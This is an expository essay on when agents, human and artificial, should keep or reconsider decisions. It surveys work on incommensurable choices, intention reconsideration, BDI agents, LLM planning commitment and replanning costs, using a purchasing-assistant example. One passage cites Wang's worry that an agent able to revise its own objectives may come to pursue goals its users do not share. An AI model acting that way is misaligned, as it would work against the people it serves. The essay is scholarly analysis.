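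*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) argues that a person's desires are often consistent with more than one ranking of the options. It discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, the wearer can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back. The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, yet the highest settings are agonising.

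Suppose the wearer has to rank the settings and concludes that they should stop no higher than 300. The next day, having forgotten this, they do the exercise again. Thoma thinks they would be unlikely to give the same answer, and that a different one could be equally permissible, since their desires for money and comfort don't determine an exact number. This is a reversal on the same grounds, and she finds nothing wrong with it. The wearer could even plan to stop at 300 and then stop at 301. It would be a mistake to keep making such exceptions until the pain became unbearable, but there are many ways to avoid that without keeping to a single ranking.

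Thoma concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory, such as ranking all options without circles and always choosing the highest, do not bind every agent that wants to achieve its ends. The best case for them applies to agents that want to be disposed to choose stably over time and across situations. Unlike Hedden, Thoma thinks falling for a money pump is often irrational, because it frustrates the agent's desires. But agents can avoid money pumps in other ways, so the danger does not by itself require stability.

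On her account, choosing by position in the investment experiments was a mistake when the prompt set a two-year deadline, because the model's instructions then settled which investment was right. When the prompt gave no deadline, the instructions may have allowed either choice. Thoma argues that sensitivity to how a choice is presented is not irrational in itself when an agent's desires permit several rankings. So although Claude Sonnet 4.6's large swings in that condition look odd, they might not be irrational.

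A purchasing assistant can have a reason to be stable that depends on what the manager wants, even if it does not want stability for its own sake. If its goal is to serve the manager, and he wants advice he can rely on from one week to the next, an unexplained reversal works against that goal.

### Whether artificial agents can settle hard choices

Altner and Thoma both assume that an agent can settle on one of several permissible options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that current artificial agents can do this as people do. He calls a choice hard when the options are incommensurable. People can often recognise such a choice, and can sometimes resolve it by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning anything new about either. Wang argues that today's artificial agents can neither recognise hard choices nor resolve them in this way.

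The first difficulty comes from the way engineers combine several objectives. Usually they give each objective a fixed weight and add up the results. Any two totals are either equal or one is higher, so this method can't represent incommensurable options. Another method lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Preventing a genocide and having a slice of cake could both be on that list, because it doesn't distinguish between options that are equal, options that are incommensurable, and options where one is far better.

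Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the rules rank the options differently. Suppose supplier A scores 9 for quality and 5 for price, while B scores 6 and 8. This table compares the two suppliers under three weightings, with and without a slightly better price from B.

| Weight on quality | A | B | B with a price score of 8.3 |
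|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.40 | 6.80 | 6.92 |
| 50% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.15 |
| 40% | 6.60 | 7.20 | 7.38 |

An agent that used only the middle row would call the suppliers equal and choose B after the small improvement. An agent that used the top and bottom rows would find the choice hard both before and after the improvement, as the test for incommensurability requires. Wang proposes this idea but has not built such a system.

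An agent that recognises a hard choice could toss a coin or drop all but one of its scoring rules, but Wang would call this picking. To resolve the choice, the agent would have to form a new preference through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider their ends or change their priorities. According to Wang, no known technology lets artificial agents change their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

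Wang doesn't try to prove that no such technology exists, and says he is relying on expert opinion. A single working example would therefore refute him, but it isn't obvious what would qualify. Evolution and upbringing shaped the way people revise their priorities, so an agent can't be ruled out just because something outside it shaped its methods. Wang answers that people don't usually revise their ends to serve a higher authority's purposes. That is a real difference in autonomy, but it doesn't show that a designed agent can't go from having no preference to having one, which is how he defines resolving a hard choice.

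A more direct test would start with an agent that had no preference between A and B, even after a small improvement to either. The agent would then deliberate without new facts and come to prefer A because it had decided to put quality first. If it still preferred A after a small improvement to B, and put quality first in similar choices later, this would be good evidence against Wang. None of the experiments on language models described earlier shows this pattern. Gemma kept its first answer when that answer was visible, but the questions were factual, and nothing suggests that Gemma had changed its priorities.

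Wang would object to using choices alone as evidence, because incommensurability, a tie and uncertainty can all produce the same choices. For example, an agent unsure of a supplier's reliability may also fail to respond to a small discount. A tester would have to remove uncertainty about the facts, and would probably need to examine how the agent reached its decision. Wang also doubts that language models make choices at all. In his view, a model asked to choose between two cities is playing the part of someone facing that decision, and the objectives it discusses are not its own. Whether the model really chooses matters less to a manager who acts on its answer, since he can still get two conflicting recommendations.

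If Wang is right, an agent that must answer a hard question can only pick, and an agent that picks afresh each time will sometimes reverse itself. The agent could instead refer the question to a person, but this would be too slow for a self-driving car. Wang is undecided whether developers should try to build agents that resolve hard choices themselves, because an agent that can revise its objectives may come to pursue goals its users do not share.

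### Exploitable, incoherent or unreliable

One reason people may call a reversal irrational is that others can exploit the agent. This applies most clearly to a naive planner with hyperbolic discounting. Suppose it is due to receive 10 in five days. It would pay up to 0.48 to exchange this for 15 in six days, and on day five it would pay up to 2.50 to change back. It would then have its original 10, less the two payments. The agent that penalises variance has the same weakness if it doesn't predict its later choice. An agent that redraws its forecasts, or chooses again between incommensurable options, will lose money whenever it pays to switch back and forth. The patient forecaster that keeps its earlier signals is safer, because its changes of mind reflect better information.

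Incoherence is a different fault, and most of these mechanisms don't involve it at any single moment. A hyperbolic discounter can rank its options consistently every day, and an assistant with conflicting defaults reaches coherent conclusions each time. But a reasoner that remembers preferring A and then adds a preference for B is incoherent, as is Qwen3-4B's trace that argued for taking $47 today and ended by choosing to wait. Conflicting answers to a factual question are harder to classify. If Gemma was about equally confident in both answers, its credence may have stayed the same while only its forced choice changed. Altner would also call it incoherent to abandon a settled decision for no new reason, but Hedden would not consider this irrational.

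The manager himself is probably complaining that he can't rely on the assistant. Any of the mechanisms can make it unreliable, even longer thinking that improves its answer. If the assistant works out on Friday that A will deliver too late, its new advice is better, but the manager may already have placed the order. Sampling and sensitivity to the order of a list cause particular trouble, because he can't tell from the file when the answer will change. Two departments could send in the same file on the same day and sign contracts with different suppliers. The assistant would serve them better by reporting that quality favours A, price favours B, and the file does not settle which matters more.

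## Intentions and rules for reconsidering them

The purchasing assistant gave the manager two different answers because it worked out its recommendation twice. The most direct remedy is to store the first recommendation and work it out again only when there is good reason. The assistant then needs a rule for what counts as a good reason, or it will keep recommending supplier A after A has gone out of business.

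Someone who has decided to take the early train normally stops comparing trains and sets an alarm. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of practical reasoning around such settled decisions, or intentions, and computer scientists soon used it to design artificial agents.

### Partial plans

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani explains Bratman's theory with the example of someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. They intend to cook pasta on Saturday and make a salad on Sunday. This plan is partial because it leaves out details such as how many grams of cheese to buy and whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first. They fill in these details as they go.

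Someone who intends to cook pasta has to look for the means, so they form a further intention to go shopping. The intention also narrows what they think about later, since they can ignore any option that conflicts with the plan. Bratman values this mainly because thinking takes time. An agent that reopened every question at every moment would get little done, and neither other people nor its own later self could coordinate with it.

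An agent still has to give up an intention sometimes. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite singer announces a concert near your home on the same night. Reconsideration is reopening the question of what to do that night. If you then choose the concert, you also have to cancel the hotel and sell the ticket, which Cariani calls revision. You can reconsider without revising anything, because you may decide on the musical again.

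A stored decision differs from a device that forces the agent to act. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) imagines a philosopher who wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment, hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink, or decide today to spill it and do so tomorrow because today's reasons still hold.

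The gym member needed something like the pill or the threat. On Ferrero's account, an ordinary decision relies on the agent's reasons staying the same, so it suits an agent that expects to keep agreeing with itself.

### When a past decision is enough to act on

In a later paper, Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, treats a decision as work that an earlier self does for a later one. The later self may act on its memory of the decision without weighing the reasons again, if four conditions hold:

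- The earlier self was not irrational or weak-willed when it decided.
- The agent is in no better position to deliberate now than it was then. For example, it has no useful new information.
- The earlier self decided by the values and concerns that the agent has now.
- The agent can reasonably expect that it would reach the same conclusion again if it deliberated under conditions as good as the first time, and without any defect it may suffer from at the moment.

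The last condition is a fuller version of the rule that did not help Paula. It lets a tired agent trust a decision it made when rested, even if it would now decide differently. The third condition excludes the hyperbolic discounter, because Ferrero treats how an agent discounts the future as part of its standpoint. Hedden, who judges each moment separately, could accept most of this, because a stored decision is part of the agent's present state.

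The fourth condition seems to fail when inference is unstable, which is when the assistant is most likely to reverse itself. Suppose the assistant would choose A in a fraction p of runs on the same file, and it has stored A. It can expect a fresh run to choose A too if p is 0.98, but not if p is 0.5, so in the second case the stored decision has no authority.

Ferrero discusses a similar problem with choices between equally good options. You are driving to a party by one of two equally good routes and have promised a friend a lift. If you pick the first route on Monday, you have no reason to expect that you will pick it again on Friday. In Ferrero's view, you can change your mind as often as you like until you tell your friend where to wait. After that, you should keep to the route because your friend is waiting there, and your original pick no longer matters. The conclusion you can carry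 over from Monday is that either route will do, since deliberating again would confirm it.

By the same reasoning, the assistant has something to store even when the file does not settle the choice between A and B. It can record that quality favours A, that price favours B and that it picked A. On Friday it can rely on the first two items. It may as well keep its pick too, but it has no reason to until someone has placed an order or otherwise acted on that pick.

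An agent's inference can be unstable even when one option is better. The small Qwen model that chose whichever investment came first was unstable on a question with a right answer. Ferrero's fourth condition depends on what the agent would conclude without its defects, so a correct stored answer would keep its authority however often a fresh run went wrong. But the agent has to know whether the options are evenly balanced or its inference is defective.

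Before storing a decision, an assistant can repeat the inference to check how consistently it produces the same choice. If nine runs out of ten favour A, the assistant can store A as its decision, and if the runs split evenly, it can store the split. The repetitions should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first option would make the same choice every time, and the assistant would store that bias as a reliable decision.

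### Bold and cautious agents

Belief-desire-intention architectures, described by Rao and Georgeff (1995), are the best-known family of designs based on these ideas. They give an agent separate stores for its information, its motives and the results of its deliberation. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack made the first detailed proposal in 1988. In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans before the agent deliberates about them, unless a second component, the filter override, lets them through. The agent deliberates about the options that the override admits but need not adopt them.

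The override has to use much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It will therefore make mistakes, sometimes reopening a question only for the agent to reach the same answer, and sometimes leaving a question closed when the agent would have changed its mind.

Pollack and Marc Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) described a simulated world they built to test such designs. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes appear. Their override made the agent reconsider its target when another hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin.

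In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a variant of this world to compare agents that reconsidered their intentions at fixed intervals. As Cariani reports, a cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a middling one after a set number of ticks, and a bold one only after completing its current intention. Bold agents performed better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents performed best when it changed very fast.

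Suppose deliberating and taking a step each take one unit of time, and the target is ten steps away. A bold agent, which deliberates only once, arrives after 11 units, while a cautious agent, which deliberates before every step, needs 20. If nothing changes on the way, the bold agent can reach nearly twice as many targets in the same time. But if targets appear and disappear every few steps, the bold agent will often walk to one that has gone, or past a better one.

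Pollack and Ringuette's agents chose a target by comparing scores or by using a formula that also included distances. Deliberating again in the same situation gave the same answer, so unnecessary reconsideration could waste time but not change their choice.

### Cariani's rule

Cariani rejects the earlier rules for deciding when an artificial agent should reopen a decision:

- Fixed intervals make the agent respond to the clock, when it should respond to changes in the world or in what it wants.
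- A margin in points works only for tasks with points, and not even for all of those. An agent that needs two more points to reach its goal should consider a two-point hole right beside it, even if it is on its way to a distant hole worth five.
- Comparing how desirable the options are overall would apply to any task, but working that out takes about as much effort as deliberating.
- Some researchers have the agent estimate whether deliberation is worthwhile. One such rule uses the agent's average distance from places on the grid and the number of new holes. It ignores what the holes are worth, and Cariani doubts that these quantities measure the value of deliberating.

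Cariani proposes that the agent compare options on single factors that it can check at almost no cost, called known determinants. An option reopens the decision if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current choice) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. The agent makes this comparison only between options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. In Cariani's own example, a hole worth seven points appears while the agent is heading for another one. The agent reconsiders if the difference in points exceeds its threshold for points, without first working out how far it would have to push the tiles.

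For the purchasing assistant, the factors might be price and delivery time, with thresholds of 10% and three days. Suppose suppliers A and B charge the same on Monday, the assistant chooses A for its quality, and B cuts its price by 12% on Wednesday. The assistant reopens the decision, though it may still prefer A. If B instead cut its price by 9%, delivered two days sooner and offered a longer warranty, the decision would stay closed even if B were now the better supplier overall. Cariani accepts such errors in exchange for a test that takes little effort to apply.

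The rule has a more serious weakness for an agent with unstable inference. Cariani's prose describes a new prospect that improves on the current choice, but the formula does not require the improvement to be new. If B was already 12% cheaper on Monday and stays that way, the assistant will reopen the decision every day. This will happen whenever one option is much better in one respect and the other is better in another. A Tileworld agent would lose a little time and reach the same answer, but the assistant could reverse its choice each time.

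The assistant could avoid this by storing the values it compared on Monday and reopening the decision only when a difference had grown by more than the threshold since then. B's price cut on Wednesday would still count toward the threshold, but the price advantage B already had on Monday would not. This version resembles Altner's rule. Neither version has experimental support yet, and Cariani calls for simulations to compare the rule with its rivals.

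### Plans in language-model agents

A language model that controls an agent can plan one step at a time or commit to a long plan at once. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compares these approaches in two text-based worlds that the agent cannot fully see at the start. In one, the agent has to find its way to a coin through nine rooms without knowing how they are connected. In the other, it has to move a household object between rooms.

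Conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. Aggressive agents made assumptions about whatever they didn't know, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed. Across three models, both kinds solved similar shares of the problems, but the conservative agents usually made far fewer failed attempts. In the coin task, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had statistics about the layout, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. Without the statistics, they made about as many calls as the conservative agents.

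The conservative agents never received these statistics, so the 40% reflects better information as well as longer commitment. Huang and colleagues also found that models treated the statistics almost as facts. This did little harm here because the figures were accurate, but an agent that stored a plan based on "83% of the time" as if it were certain could not identify which of its assumptions to doubt first.

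*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) checks whether agents' plans work. Its 50 tasks are described in ordinary language, and each has a hidden formal model that determines whether every action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. In the offline version, a system read the task and returned a complete plan. In the online version, an agent acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

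The best offline system solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Every model did worse online, and none solved more than 40%. The online version can't be harder in principle, because an agent could read the task, write a complete plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. The agents instead acted step by step, and most of their failures came from attempting actions that were impossible in the current situation. They changed the situation far more often than they inspected it.

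This suggests that some of the agents would have done better to make a plan and keep to it. But the experiment did not include an agent that did so, and more frequent inspection might have helped as much. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents.

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. This matters for stored decisions because even the simplest rule for keeping an intention, such as Broome's, lets the agent drop it once it believes the goal is impossible. An agent that rarely notices impossibility can't use that rule and may continue until it runs out of time.

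*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studis which results an agent should keep when the user changes the goal halfway through a task. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel has searched, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results are still useful. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it used the location filter's output.

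When Chowdhury asked a language model about each stored result separately, it often judged badly. For example, it might keep the rating filter because the user had said nothing about ratings. Chowdhury got better results by asking the model once what kind of change the user had made, then having an ordinary program trace which results depended on it. In 188 artificial cases, GPT-4o achieved 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 outdated results when it judged results one by one. With a single classification, it achieved all the savings and reused no outdated ones. In 1,080 travel-planning cases, correct decisions about what to keep made the work 43% cheaper than starting again.

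The program can trace these effects only if the agent has recorded which of the user's requirements each result depended on. A stored decision needs the same kind of record. If the assistant has recorded that it chose A for quality, it can infer that a change in the emissions rules may matter less than a report of faulty parts. Chowdhury wrote the users' changes from templates or had them paraphrased, so real users' changes may be harder to classify.

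### When replanning costs nothing

Bratman's argument for intentions started from the cost of thinking, but language models are making plans cheap. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, asks what reason an agent would have to keep a plan if a new one cost nothing. In the model, something has gone wrong with a plan of n actions, and the damage affects a share d of them. The agent can repair the plan or make a new one, which are worth

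repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n

new plan = V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n

V is the value of the best plan available from the present situation. Δ is how much less a repaired plan is worth, and c_R and c_P are what the agent loses by working out the repair and the new plan. The products δ_R · n and δ_P · n measure how much of the old plan the repair and the new plan change. The stability price σ is the loss that each unit of change causes to anyone who relies on the old plan.

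Tewari gives illustrative figures for a plan of 30 actions, half of them affected. The combined loss in quality and computation is 5.44 for a repair and 3 for a new plan, but the new plan changes 20.25 more units of the old one. Repair is therefore better only if σ is at least 2.44/20.25, or 0.12. If the loss from making a new plan fell to zero, σ would have to be at least 0.27. If nobody relies on the old plan, σ is zero, and the agent should make a new plan whenever anything goes wrong, provided that this is better than giving up. Tewari concludes that once replanning involves no loss, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people or agents rely on it.

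Tewari works at an investment firm, Omega Venture Partners, though readers can check the algebra themselves. The paper's numerical tests show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Tewari did not fit the model to data from real agents.

The assumption that matters most here is that a new plan achieves V, the best value available. An agent with noisy inference can't count on this. Tewari allows for an unreliable planner in an extension of the model, where a new plan succeeds with probability q and the agent otherwise falls back on an outside option worth W. If planning is free and nobody relies on the old plan, making a new one still has an expected cost of

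(1 − q) · (V − W)

With V at 40, W at 20 and a one-in-ten chance of failure, this comes to 2. If repairs always succeed, Tewari's cost figures then imply that the agent should repair any damage affecting less than about 24% of the plan. Unreliable planning is therefore a second reason to keep a plan, even by Tewari's own formula.

Noise can also do harm when every plan would succeed if the agent stuck to it. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally valuable holes it could fill, each five steps away in opposite directions, and deliberating uses no time or resources. If the agent picks one hole and keeps to it, it arrives in five steps. If it deliberates before every step and is equally likely to favour either hole each time, it needs 25 steps on average. With the holes ten steps away, it needs 10 steps if it keeps to its choice and 100 on average if it deliberates before every step.

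This is consistent with Tewari's theorem. After one step to the right, the right-hand hole is closer, so a planner that always found the best plan would continue to the right. The wandering agent loses time because its inference doesn't account for the progress it has made. A planner that gave distance some weight would lose less time, but any planner that sometimes turns back for no reason would do better if it stored its target.

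The argument from noise is weaker before the agent has made any progress. If the assistant has not yet told anyone about A and switching would waste nothing, a second run is no worse on average than the first, because both answers come from the same procedure. A second run can help if the assistant keeps both answers and can tell which is better supported, just as the forgetful forecaster would have gained by keeping both forecasts. Noise is therefore always a reason to record the earlier decision, but a reason to stand by it only once switching would waste something.

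### When the stored decision may be wrong

An agent that stores its decisions may store a bad one. If the assistant misread a delivery date on Monday, keeping to its decision preserves the mistake, whereas a fresh run might correct it. An updateless agent avoids some of this risk because it recomputes its policy from its prior each time, but it must be able to repeat that calculation reliably.

The agent could therefore review its stored decisions and drop any that it now judges unjustified. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues against a similar rule for beliefs. Suppose an agent has correctly concluded that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any error. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning. Agolli shows that a rule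 requiring the agent to give up its conclusion in such cases can make it worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

The argument uses an invented set of 1,000 conclusions that have all received a warning. Only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion when an internal signal is present, which happens in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Each sound conclusion it keeps earns a point and each unsound one loses a point, so it scores 95 − 45 = 50. The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has other information, such as the result of a fallible check, and judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly.

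| Among the 140 conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |

If the agent had to drop everything its self-assessment rejected, it would keep only the first row and score 37. The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it would overrule the agent. Those are the cases where the signal is present, and the signal usually indicates sound reasoning.

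The rejections are still useful because they show which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent gains one point for each sound conclusion it reports to others, loses one for each unsound conclusion it reports, and loses 0.2 points for each conclusion it verifies first. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13 points. Verifying them all and reporting only the sound ones scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Agolli therefore recommends checking whenever a conclusion and a self-assessment disagree, without deciding in advance which to trust. Training an agent so that the two always agree could remove the disagreements that prompt these checks.

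No one knows whether any current model has this structure. Such a model would need a signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound and affects which conclusions it keeps, but that its self-assessment can't access. Agolli cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence predicts whether it will change its answer, but notes that existing studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

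The argument carries over well to decisions that have a right answer. Always keeping the stored decision and always adopting the latest one both remove disagreement, but both can discard information. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in 80% of runs, and its errors are independent across runs. If there are two possible answers, two runs will agree 68% of the time, and the answer they share will be right in 94% of those cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Either rule gives the right answer 80% of the time, but reliably checking the disagreements raises this to 96%.

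To benefit from this, the agent has to hide its stored decision from itself while it deliberates again. Otherwise it may keep the answer it can see, as Gemma did, which removes the disagreement without giving any evidence about which answer was right. The errors also have to differ between runs. If the model misreads the same fifth of all files every time, its runs will always agree, and no disagreement will prompt a check. Unlike Agolli's two processes, two runs on the same file have the same information, so a useful check would draw on another source, such as a call to the supplier.

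The argument applies less well when the options are incommensurable. If A and B really cannot be ranked on quality and price, no check can establish which recommendation was right. The assistant can then conclude from the disagreement only that the file does not settle the choice.

Decisions also differ from beliefs because the agent eventually has to act. Agolli's agent can keep believing in the security flaw while marking that belief as doubtful, but the assistant can't split the order between suppliers if the company needs all the parts from one source. It can only delay the order while it checks, which is worthwhile only as long as the delay does less harm than a mistake would.
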